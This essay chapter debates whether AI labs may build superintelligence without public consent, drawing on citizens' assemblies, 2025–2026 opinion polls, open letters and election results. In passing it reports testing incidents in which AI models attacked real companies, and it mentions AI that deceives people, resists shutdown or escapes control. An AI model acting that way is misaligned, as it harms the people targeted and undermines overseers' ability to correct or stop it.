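Before anyone can hand authority to a superintelligence, somebody has to build one. So far the labs have made that decision themselves, and many critics think it was never theirs to make. Their case is usually some version of the consent argument:

1. Building superintelligence imposes a grave risk on everyone.
2. Imposing such a risk requires the consent of the people exposed to it, or a legitimate public decision.
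3. The labs have neither.
4. Therefore the labs act wrongly.

In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, Émile Torres (2026) accuses AI companies of talking about democracy while deploying extremely dangerous technology without people's consent. Lovely makes a similar charge against Amodei, who pursued AI while believing it could cause human extinction. Lovely asks readers to imagine an entrepreneur who built the first nuclear weapons and was merely open to the idea that governments should have a say in their use.

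The argument holds even if building superintelligence is worth the risk. A surgeon who operates without a patient's permission wrongs the patient even if the operation succeeds. Someone could therefore accept Bostrom's calculations in favour of an early launch and still think the labs have no right to go ahead.

### Whether a lab imposes the risk

The labs themselves warn that fast development could lead to human extinction, as *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) points out. A 5% chance of extinction, the median answer in surveys of AI researchers, is equivalent to an expected 410 million deaths. Even a 0.1% chance would be equivalent to 8.2 million.

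A single lab can reply that its own share of the risk is much smaller. Suppose the overall risk is 5%, and would be 4.8% if one lab closed, because the others would carry on. That lab adds 0.2 percentage points, which still comes to about 16 million deaths on average. But if the lab is more careful than the rivals that would replace it, closing it might raise the risk to 5.2%, in which case keeping it open would make everyone safer.

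This is a serious defence, but every lab can believe it is more careful than the others, and they cannot all be right. A new competitor also gives the existing ones a reason to hurry. At most, the defence excuses one lab for joining a race that others had already started. It doesn't show that the labs as a group have the right to take the risk.

### Technologies that nobody voted on

People routinely impose risks on one another without asking. Traffic kills about 1.2 million people a year, roughly one person in 7,000, and drivers don't get permission from each pedestrian. Most people accept this because the risk is small, nearly everyone benefits from roads, and laws regulate who may drive and how. A 5% risk of extinction equals about 340 years of traffic deaths in expected lives lost, and no comparable law governs who may build a superintelligence. The second premise needs the word "grave"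 because it would otherwise forbid driving too.

Defenders of the labs also point out that nobody held a vote on the steam engine, electricity or the internet, although each changed the lives of people who had no say. If inventors had needed everyone's permission, the industrial revolution might never have happened, and most people would be much poorer. On this view, a liberal society lets people build and sell what they like as long as they obey the law.

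The comparison is a good reason not to require a vote on every invention. It is less convincing for superintelligence, which might leave no one alive to correct the harm it did. People could correct the harm that earlier technologies did. For example, governments limited working hours in factories decades after the first factories opened. Societies have also sometimes decided in advance whether to use a technology. Dozens of countries have banned human reproductive cloning, and in 1978 Austrians voted narrowly against opening a nuclear power station that was already built.

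Some critics go further and call launching AGI an act of aggression, even if the AGI is perfectly aligned. They worry that a system that obeys its makers would spread its makers' values. An army of obedient AIs would also have no soldiers who might refuse orders, so another country might see an AGI project as preparation for conquest and respond with force.

This version of the argument assumes that one project would get far ahead of the rest. If many developers had similar systems, customers could choose the one that served them best. Critics also argue that inventing a technology is different from attacking someone with it. They give the example of the Wright brothers, who invented the airplane but did not bomb anyone. This distinction is harder to maintain for AI, because some people who worry about superintelligence already discuss using the first superintelligent system to stop anyone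 from building another.

### Unanimous consent and the cost of delay

A rule requiring the consent of every person on Earth would in practice permanently forbid building superintelligence. If one person in a million objected, 8,200 people could each veto it, and more than two billion children are too young to consent.

Requiring unanimous consent would rule out stopping development as well as continuing it. If superintelligence brings the cures its supporters expect, millions of people could die for each year of delay, and they have not agreed to wait. Treating either option as the default would decide the question in advance.

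Opponents of the labs can reply that failing to rescue someone is not the same as endangering them. A company whose superintelligence kills people has caused their deaths, whereas a company that declines to build one has not caused the death of someone who dies of cancer in 2035, even if a superintelligence would have saved them. This argument justifies a lab's choice not to build, but it is weaker when a government stops willing developers, because someone who blocks a rescue is more responsible for the result than someone who doesn't attempt one.

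A country that pauses AI development this year can also restart it next year, whereas nobody could undo an extinction. But the delay is irreversible for people who die in the meantime.

The consent argument holds despite both problems because its second premise offers public decisions as an alternative to individual consent. Societies already decide this way when people cannot all agree and every option hurts somebody, as with taxes, wars and vaccination rules. People who lose such a decision have not consented to the result, but they had a say and can try to change it. The objection about delay makes public decisions more important, because it shows that restraint needs public justification too.

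### Whether a public decision already exists

In the United States, where most frontier labs are based, a few officials and executives have made the main decisions about advanced AI. According to Austin, the heads of the leading companies met President Trump in late September 2026 and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement to regulate themselves. The next morning, the Federal Trade Commission revealed that it was investigating several of the signatories. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also setting up the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they will fund, to coordinate safety tests and incident reporting.

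The companies say they modelled this body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees the brokers' body, but none oversees the AI companies' body. Austin concludes that none of these arrangements came from legislation, a transparent process or a public vote.

The best answer to the third premise is that an elected government has decided. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Trump has rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". Congress could have restricted the labs but has not, and in a free country people may normally do what the law does not forbid.

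One weakness of this answer is that an election decides who governs but doesn't show what voters think about each issue. In 2026 polls, between 55% and 77% of Americans said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. A second weakness is that the United States has about 4% of the world's people, and a superintelligence that escaped control would affect other countries too. Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* warns that institutions arising only in Washington and among its allies will serve their members and leave everyone else to deal with the consequences.

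Using a chatbot to write a letter is not agreeing to the creation of a superintelligence, so a lab cannot claim that its customers have consented. And although OpenAI passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, about seven billion people do not use ChatGPT.

Amodei has said more than most about sharing control. In September he told CBS that one government could abuse the technology as easily as one company could, and suggested oversight or "joint governance" by a group of elected governments. He added that this would take years. As Lovely points out, Amodei thinks powerful AI could arrive as soon as next year, so the public might get a say only after the most important decision has been made.

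The third premise is therefore true for most of the world and at least plausible for the United States. But the labs may not be the only ones at fault, because a company cannot hold a referendum or pass a law. A lab that asked for a public decision would have a good answer to the argument if it stopped building until one was made, but a weaker answer if it continued.

Even if every premise is true, the argument does not show that superintelligence should never exist. It would still permit a lab to go ahead despite the risk if a legitimate public body approved the project. Lovely doubts that such approval would ever come, and asks whether any public would vote to build a technology designed to replace its own labour, or to permit recursive self-improvement.

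### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

Many AI companies say that they are democratising AI, which sounds like an answer to the consent argument. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, found that people use the phrase for four different aims:

| What people share | Example | Possible conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Anyone can make pictures with Stable Diffusion | A tool for discovering drugs can also help people design poisons |
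| Development | Over 1,000 volunteers built the language model BLOOM | Outsiders can remove a model's safeguards |
| Profits | A company gives away part of an enormous profit | The company keeps control of the technology |
| Governance | The public helps decide who may build or use AI | Voters may choose to restrict use and development |

The benefits of AI can sometimes be shared without giving everyone access to the technology. Seger and colleagues suggest that a few licensed researchers could use a dangerous drug-discovery system while everyone who needed the resulting medicines could get them.

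Restricted access can also be hard to maintain. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and somebody leaked them within about a week. When Google published a method for copying an artist's style but withheld the code, one person recreated it for Stable Diffusion in 11 days.

Profit-sharing proposals include a basic income and the "Windfall Clause". Under the clause, a company would commit in advance to donating a meaningful part of its yearly profit if that profit exceeded a set share of the world's economic output, such as 1%. One per cent of world output is now more than $1 trillion, several times what any company has ever earned in a year.

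Only shared governance addresses the consent argument. A lab that gave everyone free access to its models and a share of the profits would still have exposed them to the risk without asking. Seger and colleagues conclude that democratisation is not good in itself, and that shared governance should settle conflicts between the other three aims. If most people want access to a dangerous model restricted, respecting their decision means fewer people can use it.

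In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich makes five objections to involving more people in more decisions about AI. He argues that wider participation does not respond to a real need for legitimacy, that it duplicates existing institutions, and that it uses a lot of time and money, which creates injustices of its own. He also considers it morally short-sighted, because the public can overlook serious problems, and the wrong remedy for the injustices that lead people to ask for it. He would rather make the agencies and officials that carry out collective decisions more democratic.

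These objections are strong when the decision is about a chatbot's tone, because few people would want to spend a weekend on it, and those who did would probably have more free time than most. The objection about legitimacy is much weaker when a decision could kill everyone. Himmelreich's solution would also fit the consent argument, because the premise requires a legitimate public decision. A legislature or an accountable regulator could make one without involving the whole public.

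### What the labs have asked the public

Several labs have tried asking the public directly. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore describes the main experiments and urges the labs to repeat them on a much larger scale.

In 2023, OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme chose 10 teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and paid each $100,000 to develop ways of collecting public opinions about how AI should behave. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could support. In a 2025 project called "collective alignment", OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge its models' answers, compared their judgements with its own rules, and changed some rules where the two differed.

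Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran Collective Constitutional AI in 2023. About 1,000 Americans proposed principles for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. Researchers removed duplicates, reworded some principles and trained an experimental model on the result. In some areas, this model gave less biased answers than one trained on principles that Anthropic's staff had written.

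| Experiment | Who took part | What they discussed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Democratic Inputs (2023) | 10 teams, each with its own participants | Ways to collect public input |
| OpenAI, collective alignment (2025) | Over 1,000 people worldwide | How models should answer |
| Anthropic, Collective Constitutional AI (2023) | About 1,000 Americans | Principles for a chatbot |
| Anthropic, interviews by AI (2025) | Nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries | How they use AI and what they hope for |
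| Meta, Community Forum (2022) | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries | Bullying in virtual reality |
| Meta, Community Forums (2023 and 2024) | Over 1,000 people each time | How chatbots should treat users |

All of these experiments were about how a product should behave, not whether the company should build more powerful AI. Anthropic also interviewed only people who already used Claude, so the interviews could not show what everyone else thinks.

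Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, offer a scale for measuring how much power such exercises give away:

- **Level 0:** The company decides alone.
- **Level 1:** A public process gives advice, which the company interprets as it likes.
- **Level 2:** The public process writes a rule, which takes effect unless the company vetoes it by a procedure fixed in advance.
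- **Level 3:** The result is binding as long as it is feasible.
- **Level 4:** A binding process starts automatically when a set condition is met.
- **Level 5:** The public process also decides when and how to hold such processes.

Collective Constitutional AI arguably belongs at Level 1. Anthropic later used one clause from it in training a model that it released, but the company chose the clause. Lovely calls such exercises little more than "market research", since companies can use the answers however they like. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, written by a small internal team with help from a few outside experts and from Claude itself.

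That is a little unfair, because the experiments showed that ordinary people can write usable rules for an AI. But the consent argument requires at least Level 3. At Level 1, a lab could ask people whether to build a superintelligence and build it even if they said no. At Level 4, the question would go to the public whenever a lab planned to train a model above an agreed size.

Ovadya and colleagues warn that a higher level of public control is not always better. If participants are badly informed or unrepresentative of the population, a binding process commits everyone to a poor decision. In addition, a company can bind only itself, so if one lab let the public stop it, its competitors could continue.

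### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly tries to combine a representative group with informed discussion. The organisers choose members by lot, much as courts choose jurors, and adjust the selection so that the group resembles the population in traits such as age, sex and region. They then give the members a question to answer, called the "remit". The guidance excerpted in *Reimagining Democracy for AI* recommends paying members and providing childcare, so that busy and poor people can attend. It also recommends giving members briefings and access to experts.

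Taiwan held a citizens' assembly on AI in 2024, when scammers were using deepfakes in online advertisements. The government sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers asking what to do about them. From the people who responded, it chose a statistically representative group of 447. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, says the members sat at tables of ten, and each had to persuade the other nine before an idea could go forward. AI helped run the discussion but did not take part in it.

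A small group chosen at random can show a lot about what a whole population thinks. If the population were evenly split on a yes-or-no question, a random group of 447 would usually come within about five percentage points of that split. Real assemblies are less accurate, because many people ignore the invitation and those who accept may differ from those who do not.

In September 2026, Landemore and Tang proposed an assembly to set the pace of frontier AI. Their essay, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), responds to Amodei's call that month to slow AI development. Altman and Musk quickly agreed with Amodei, but Landemore and Tang argue that the labs cannot stop racing just by agreeing to, because American companies fear one another and the American and Chinese governments fear each other.

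They compare the situation to a "stag hunt", a game theory problem from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare alone, but then the stag escapes. Every hunter would rather share the stag, so a hunter leaves only if he doubts that the others will stay.

Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 4 points to each lab, racing is worth 3 whatever the others do, and slowing down while anyone else races is worth nothing. A lab should slow down if it thinks the chance that all the others will do so is above 75%. If there are five labs, and each of the other four independently has a 90% chance of keeping an agreement to slow down, the chance that all four keep it is 66%, so the lab should race. If each has a 95% chance, the combined chance is 81%, so the lab should slow down.

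Landemore and Tang therefore want to increase trust, which they think requires both verification and a witness that all sides believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. But the labs would engage these evaluators and define the risk limits themselves, which would not reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. As the witness, Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the labs and national governments.

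The plan works only if the race is a stag hunt. If winning alone were worth 5 points, a lab would do better by racing even if it completely trusted the others. Trump's remark that the winner of AI "wins" suggests that his government sees the race this way. Landemore and Tang answer that a temporary lead is worth less than shared safety because it could ruin everyone, including whoever is ahead. Whether the powers accept this depends on how dangerous they think AI is, so an assembly might help more by changing their beliefs about the risk than by reassuring them about one another.

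#### Selection and independence

In a world assembly of 1,000 members that matched the world's population, about 178 would come from India, 173 from China and 42 from the United States, a very different mix from the current debate. A country with fewer than eight million people would often have no member. This is fair by the usual standard of one person, one vote, but it gives the two governments that matter most little reason to agree in advance to accept the result.

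Tang also acknowledges that even an assembly of 10,000 would leave out nearly everyone, and so wants local meetings that anyone can join. Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* is more sceptical. It criticises the idea that a well-chosen group can reason its way past deep public disagreement, and argues that lasting democratic publics are more promising. A trade union or a campaign, for example, can keep fighting for a decision long after an assembly has ended.

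Landemore's August plan shows how hard it would be to achieve independence. Because a full global process could take years, she proposed three stages. First, AI chatbots would ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI and what it should never do. People would then debate the results online. Finally, local and national assemblies would feed into a global one, which could approve, change or replace the earlier drafts.

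The first stage could produce a draft within months, but it would run on the labs' own models. Landemore cites an *Economist* investigation that found the values of 25 leading models were often more extreme than those of the average person in any of 88 countries. She accepts that a summary written by such models could be biased, and would rely on the later stages to correct the bias. The labs would still control the questions and the first draft, and many participants might never see a later version.

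#### Expertise and speed

Members chosen by lot would know little about AI at first. The essay *What an AI Citizens Assembly Should and Should Not Decide* deals with this by dividing the work:

| Task | Is it suitable for an assembly? |
|---|---|
| Deciding what society values and how much risk to accept | Yes |
| Finding out why an AI system failed | No, this needs specialists and sometimes secret information |
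| Responding to an emergency | Only by setting limits for officials in advance |
| Judging afterwards whether officials acted properly | Yes |

The division fits the consent argument well. Experts know more than other people about how likely a catastrophe is, but not about how much risk is worth accepting. An assembly could decide that a 1% risk of extinction is too high and leave experts to estimate the risk from a particular system. But experts disagree so widely about these estimates that its members would probably have to decide which experts to believe.

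Speed is a more difficult problem. The 150 members of France's Citizens' Convention for Climate met for seven weekends over about nine months to produce 149 proposals. The labs release several new models in that time. An assembly could still work if it set general limits early and met again when circumstances changed. The European Union has repeated the process more often, completing 10 panels with about 2,000 people in total, according to *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*.

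Holding a citizens' assembly too early is also risky. *World Citizen Assembly About AI Announcement* imagines that a world assembly on climate in the early 1970s might have called air pollution urgent and climate change a problem for later, and that governments might have quoted that answer for decades. The post also expects that outside a few countries, most assemblies would not raise AI safety unless the organisers put it on the agenda. But organisers who chose the agenda would also influence the answer, so for an assembly on whether to build superintelligence, supporters and opponents would need to agree on the briefing materials.

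#### Enforcement

A global assembly would have no police and no power over chips. Landemore compares the document her August plan would produce to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners have cited for decades. She hopes countries that refused to take part would lose access to joint safety research and preferential supplies of chips. Such penalties would work poorly against the United States, whose companies design most of the best chips and lead most of the research.

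Existing international bodies have the same weakness. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance to assess evidence and build agreement (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). The campaign Citizens' Track on AI wants citizens' assemblies to be part of such international discussions. A permanent Global Citizens' Assembly is also being organised, but it would begin with climate, according to *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025).

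A lab could promise to obey an assembly, which would make the assembly's decision binding on that lab. But its own government might punish it for keeping the promise. Austin reports that shortly before the White House accord, Trump threatened to use criminal and regulatory powers against frontier companies that tried to slow AI development. An American lab that stopped because a global assembly told it to could then be disobeying its elected president, even if it had the world's consent.

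## What the public wants

No country has voted on whether to build superintelligence, so opinion polls are the best available evidence of what the public would choose. However, most polls ask about AI in general rather than superintelligence.

### The Future of Life Institute's poll

The best-known figures come from a survey that the Future of Life Institute commissioned in 2025. Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, questioned 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October. The firm's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points.

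Respondents first read descriptions of two kinds of AI. "Expert-level AI" would work autonomously and match skilled professionals at many tasks. "Superhuman AI", the poll's term for superintelligence, would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". The descriptions mentioned both the benefits that supporters expect and the risks that critics fear. Respondents then said how each kind should be developed:

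| Answer | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 17% | 30% |
| Only after confirming that it can be controlled and made safe | 40% | 34% |
| Answers the pollster classed as ambiguous | 22% | 16% |
| Through normal business processes | about 12% | about 11% |
| As quickly as possible | 5% | 5% |

The top two rows for superhuman AI add up to the 64% reported in the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). That figure combines people who reject the technology outright with people who would accept it once it was safe, as Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* made clear.

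The institute describes the 5% as support for "the status quo of fast, unregulated development". That figure is too low, because "normal business processes" is also a fair description of how the labs work now. Including people who chose that answer brings support for something like the status quo to about 16%. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, went further and said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. His figure includes everyone who didn't choose the fastest option, even people who were unsure. The poll still found four times as many people against building superhuman AI under present conditions as in favour.

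### Other polls on building superintelligence

Several other pollsters have asked about AI that outperforms people. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports a poll from summer 2025. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, describes a second poll by Bryson Gillette. Common Dreams covers a poll by the progressive firm Data for Progress about a bill proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. In Britain, YouGov ran a poll for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence.

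| Poll | Date | Sample | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for ControlAI | January 2025 | 2,344 British adults | Ban the development of smarter-than-human AI | 60% in favour |
| Verasight | July–August 2025 | 1,509 US adults | Temporarily pause AI that can outperform humans at most tasks | 67% in favour, 16% against |
| Data for Progress | September 2026 | Over 1,300 likely US voters | Pause advanced AI for now and ban superintelligence permanently | 68% in favour, 25% against |
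| Bryson Gillette | September 2026 | 1,000 registered US voters | Companies build superintelligent AI | 58% against |

In the last poll, 61% also thought people would keep little or no control over a superintelligence. Most Democrats (72%) and most Republicans (63%) supported the Sanders and Casar bill.

### Attitudes to AI in general

Independent polls have mostly asked about the pace of AI. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC interviewed 2,140 US adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. Overall, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, as did 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Another 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

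Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found almost the same share, 63%, in February. The testing incidents in which AI models attacked real companies became public between these two polls, so they seem to have changed few minds about the pace. Pew also let people answer "not sure", and 16% did. The "too fast" share hardly differed, so unsure people probably answer "about right" or "too slow" when they have to choose.

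Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 39% of Americans think AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. The increase was largest among adults under 30, from 36% to 47%. Among all Americans, 9% think AI does more good than harm.

Americans worry about AI more than people in most other countries do. When Pew surveyed 25 countries in 2025, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, compared with a median of 34% across the countries and 16% in South Korea. American polls are therefore a poor guide to what the world wants, and people in countries where fewer worry about AI in general might also be more willing to build superintelligence.

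### How wording changes the answers

Bryson Gillette's two polls show how much results depend on the answers offered. In 2026, 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI, but in 2025 only 30% said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. Opposition probably did not double in a year. The 2025 question let people accept the technology on condition that it was proven safe, and 34% did. If they could only support or oppose companies building it now, people with that view would probably oppose it. If everyone in the 30% did too, about four in five of the 34% would be enough to bring the total to 58%.

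Other differences may have contributed. The 2026 poll covered registered voters instead of all adults, and it asked about companies, so people who would trust a government project might still have objected. It also followed a summer of alarming news.

Support for a pause also depends on the alternatives a poll offers. In the 2025 poll, 64% supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until developers proved it safe. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered four options for the pace of development. Only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, while 47% chose to slow down. Supporters and opponents of a pause can therefore both cite accurate poll results. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

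A middle option can hide a preference as well. Gallup let people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% did. Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's daily lives:

| | Gallup | Quinnipiac |
|---|---|---|
| More harm than good | 39% | 53% |
| More good than harm | 9% | 34% |
| Equal, or no opinion | 52% | 13% |

Pessimists outnumber optimists by more than four to one in Gallup's version and by about three to two in Quinnipiac's. Many people in Gallup's middle group apparently lean towards optimism, although some of the difference between the polls may come from asking about daily life instead of society.

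### Sponsors and their questions

A sponsor can influence a poll's result by choosing the question, without falsifying anything. The Sanders and Casar bill would ban programs that surpass human thinking and resist attempts to shut them down, and few people would defend a machine that resists being shut down. The question also combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban, so respondents who wanted only the pause could not say so.

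Questions can favour the other side too. In December 2025, Fox News asked voters to choose between developing AI carefully and advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. That wording gave people a patriotic reason to choose speed, but only two in ten did.

In the same poll, people were also asked who should oversee AI. The technology industry came first with 28%, ahead of state governments on 26%, Congress on 24% and the president on 11%. That doesn't show that most people trust the industry, because the three parts of government together got 61%. In Bryson Gillette's 2025 poll, where scientific organisations were also an option, technology companies came fourth. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

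Campaign groups tend to find more support for slowing AI down. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* cites a poll in which the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, found that 72% of Americans preferred to slow AI down. In the AIMS survey itself, 30% thought the pace of AI development was fine, 19% were uncertain and 2.5% thought it was too slow, which leaves just under half who thought it was too fast. When the institute asked a more detailed version of its question, support for speeding up rose from 8% to 15%, but support for slowing down stayed at 72%.

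The AI Policy Institute's more recent poll, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), found that voters preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative offered. The preference for caution is one of the most reliable findings in this field, since it appears whoever pays for the poll. The polls are much less reliable on whether people want a ban, a pause or only stricter rules.

### What people know and how much they care

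Americans know less about AI than they think. Gallup found that 70% call themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about it. In a 2025 Bryson Gillette survey, only 24% of respondents got at least 12 of 16 items right on what AI could already do.

People who scored well on the AI knowledge test were more opposed to superhuman AI. Among high scorers, 72% wanted it never built, or built only once it was safe, compared with 49% of low scorers. The Future of Life Institute presents this as evidence that knowledge leads to caution, but the test partly measured worry. Two of its questions were whether AI can deceive people and whether it can act to prevent its own shutdown, and people who already fear AI are more likely to get those right. Among people who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert, 46% supported unrestricted development.

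Some respondents may also have misunderstood the questions. Bryson Gillette asked whether various risks were good or bad reasons *not* to develop superhuman AI, and 23% said that possible human extinction was a bad reason. A few may have meant that extinction was too unlikely to matter, but others probably missed the "not". If so, the same mistake would affect every answer in that part of the survey.

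Polls also seldom require people to make trade-offs. In the AP-NORC survey, about eight in ten respondents said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers, and roughly half about promoting innovation. Respondents could call all of these important, so their answers do not show which they would sacrifice. Quinnipiac did include a trade-off when it found 86% support for independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", but most Americans already want slower development, so for them it would not be a sacrifice.

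A harder test of public opinion would include the medical benefits. In a 2025 poll, 83% of respondents thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI, while 58% thought ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to develop superhuman AI and 22% thought it was a bad one. Most respondents therefore accept the starting point of the case for building superintelligence, but the poll did not ask how many years of medical progress they would give up for safety.

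### Using AI while opposing it

Americans have become more critical of AI while using it more. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share who use AI every day in their personal lives rose from 14% in April 2025 to 21% that November, while the share who never use it fell from 51% to 38%. According to Pew Research Center (2026), about one in four adults now use chatbots daily. In a February poll by YouGov (2026), 63% had used AI, but 58% trusted it little or not at all.

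The two trends are compatible. A student may use a chatbot because her classmates do, yet wish none of them had it. She may also find it useful but see no need for anything more powerful. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that most people would want a human involved in reading medical scans even if AI were proven more accurate. This is evidence against the idea that people will hand decisions over to AI as soon as it makes better ones.

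People who use AI often are more likely to support faster development. In 2025, 39% of daily users supported unrestricted development of advanced AI, and people who wanted superhuman AI developed quickly or through normal business were more likely than others to be daily users. Using AI might make people more confident in it, or enthusiasts might use it more. Daily users still supported regulation more than unrestricted development.

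### Three open letters

Organised opposition has become more specific since 2023, moving from a short pause to a prohibition on superintelligence.

**The pause letter (March 2023).** The Future of Life Institute asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Over 33,700 people signed, including Bengio, Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two colleagues objected that the letter focused on imagined future AI and neglected present harms, such as exploiting workers and using people's data without permission. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought six months was far too short. No major lab paused, and Musk launched his own AI company that year.

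**The extinction statement (May 2023).** The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the danger of human extinction from AI ought to be "a global priority", as it is for pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it, along with Hinton and Bengio. The statement asked for no particular action, so company heads could sign it and keep building AI. The computer scientist Andrew Ng later accused large companies of encouraging fear of extinction to get regulations that would burden their open-source competitors.

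The **Statement on Superintelligence** (October 2025) is the first of the three to oppose superintelligence by name. It calls for a prohibition on developing it, at least until there is broad scientific consensus that this will be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Fortune (2025) counted more than 1,000 signatories at the launch. The total has since reached at least 71,390, including 5,000 that the Future of Life Institute attributes to a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

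The signatories are politically diverse. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon alongside Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and evangelical leaders alongside the actor Stephen Fry. Five Nobel laureates and Prince Harry also signed. The three lab chiefs who had signed the extinction statement did not sign this call. The list shows that opposition is not confined to one party or profession, but it doesn't measure how common opposition is, because people chose to sign.

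Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, dismissed the statement at the time as too vague to turn into policy. Neither condition has a threshold, so nobody can say whether 60% support in polls would count as strong public buy-in, or how many dissenting scientists would prevent a consensus. The text calls for a "prohibition", but the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed it, says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. This ambiguity probably helped attract so many signatures. The 64% in the 2025 poll similarly included both people who wanted superintelligence never to be built and people who wanted it once it was safe.

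### The November 2026 elections

Democrats won both houses of the US Congress by wide margins in November 2026. Trahan (2026), a Democratic congresswoman, argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that voters backed limits on AI, a reading that suits her party. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* also attributes the victories at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology.

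There is better evidence for other causes. PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) reports a survey of voters in all 50 states, most of whom seemed exhausted and exasperated by Trump. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) concludes that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Hashim writes for Transformer, whose publisher receives money from the Future of Life Institute, a donor that might have preferred a different conclusion.

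Voters did act on AI when the question was local, passing more than 30 ballot measures to restrict data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls in which over half of voters called data centres a major factor, although not the most important one. Large majorities opposed having a data centre built in their community.

Most people who opposed data centres voted for Democrats, but this does not show that the issue won the party votes. Suppose 75% of voters opposed a local data centre and Democrats got 54% of the vote. Even if the issue changed nobody's choice, about 54% of opponents would have voted Democratic. Most Republicans also opposed a new data centre in their area, yet they mainly voted for Republican candidates.

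People may vote against a data centre because they dislike the noise or fear a higher electricity bill, rather than because they oppose superintelligence. They might accept the same building in another state. People who fear superintelligence also had little reason to choose a party on that basis. In the AP-NORC poll before the election, 23% trusted Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

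## Whether development can be stopped

Most Americans want slower AI development, but what they want matters only if somebody can slow it. People who think nobody can usually rely on some version of the inevitability argument:

1. If we do not build superintelligence, someone else will.
2. They will be more careless than we are, or have worse aims.
3. Therefore holding back would be useless, and probably harmful.

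"We" may be a company thinking of its competitors, or the United States thinking of China. After the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, warned that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes this warning and answers it with game theory.

### Three claims in one argument

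People who say that someone else will build superintelligence may mean any of three things:

- It will exist sooner or later, whatever anyone does.
- No single actor can stop it.
- The identity of the first builder will decide the outcome for everyone.

The least convincing claim is that general AI will be built whatever anyone does. In *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (2025), an essay written after a course on AI safety, Nate Sharpe objects that technology is "the product of human choices". Building the most capable models takes enormous data centres, which only a few companies can afford. The AI researcher Carl Shulman, commenting on the essay, pointed out that the American and Chinese governments could stop their own companies from racing if they thought the danger was serious enough.

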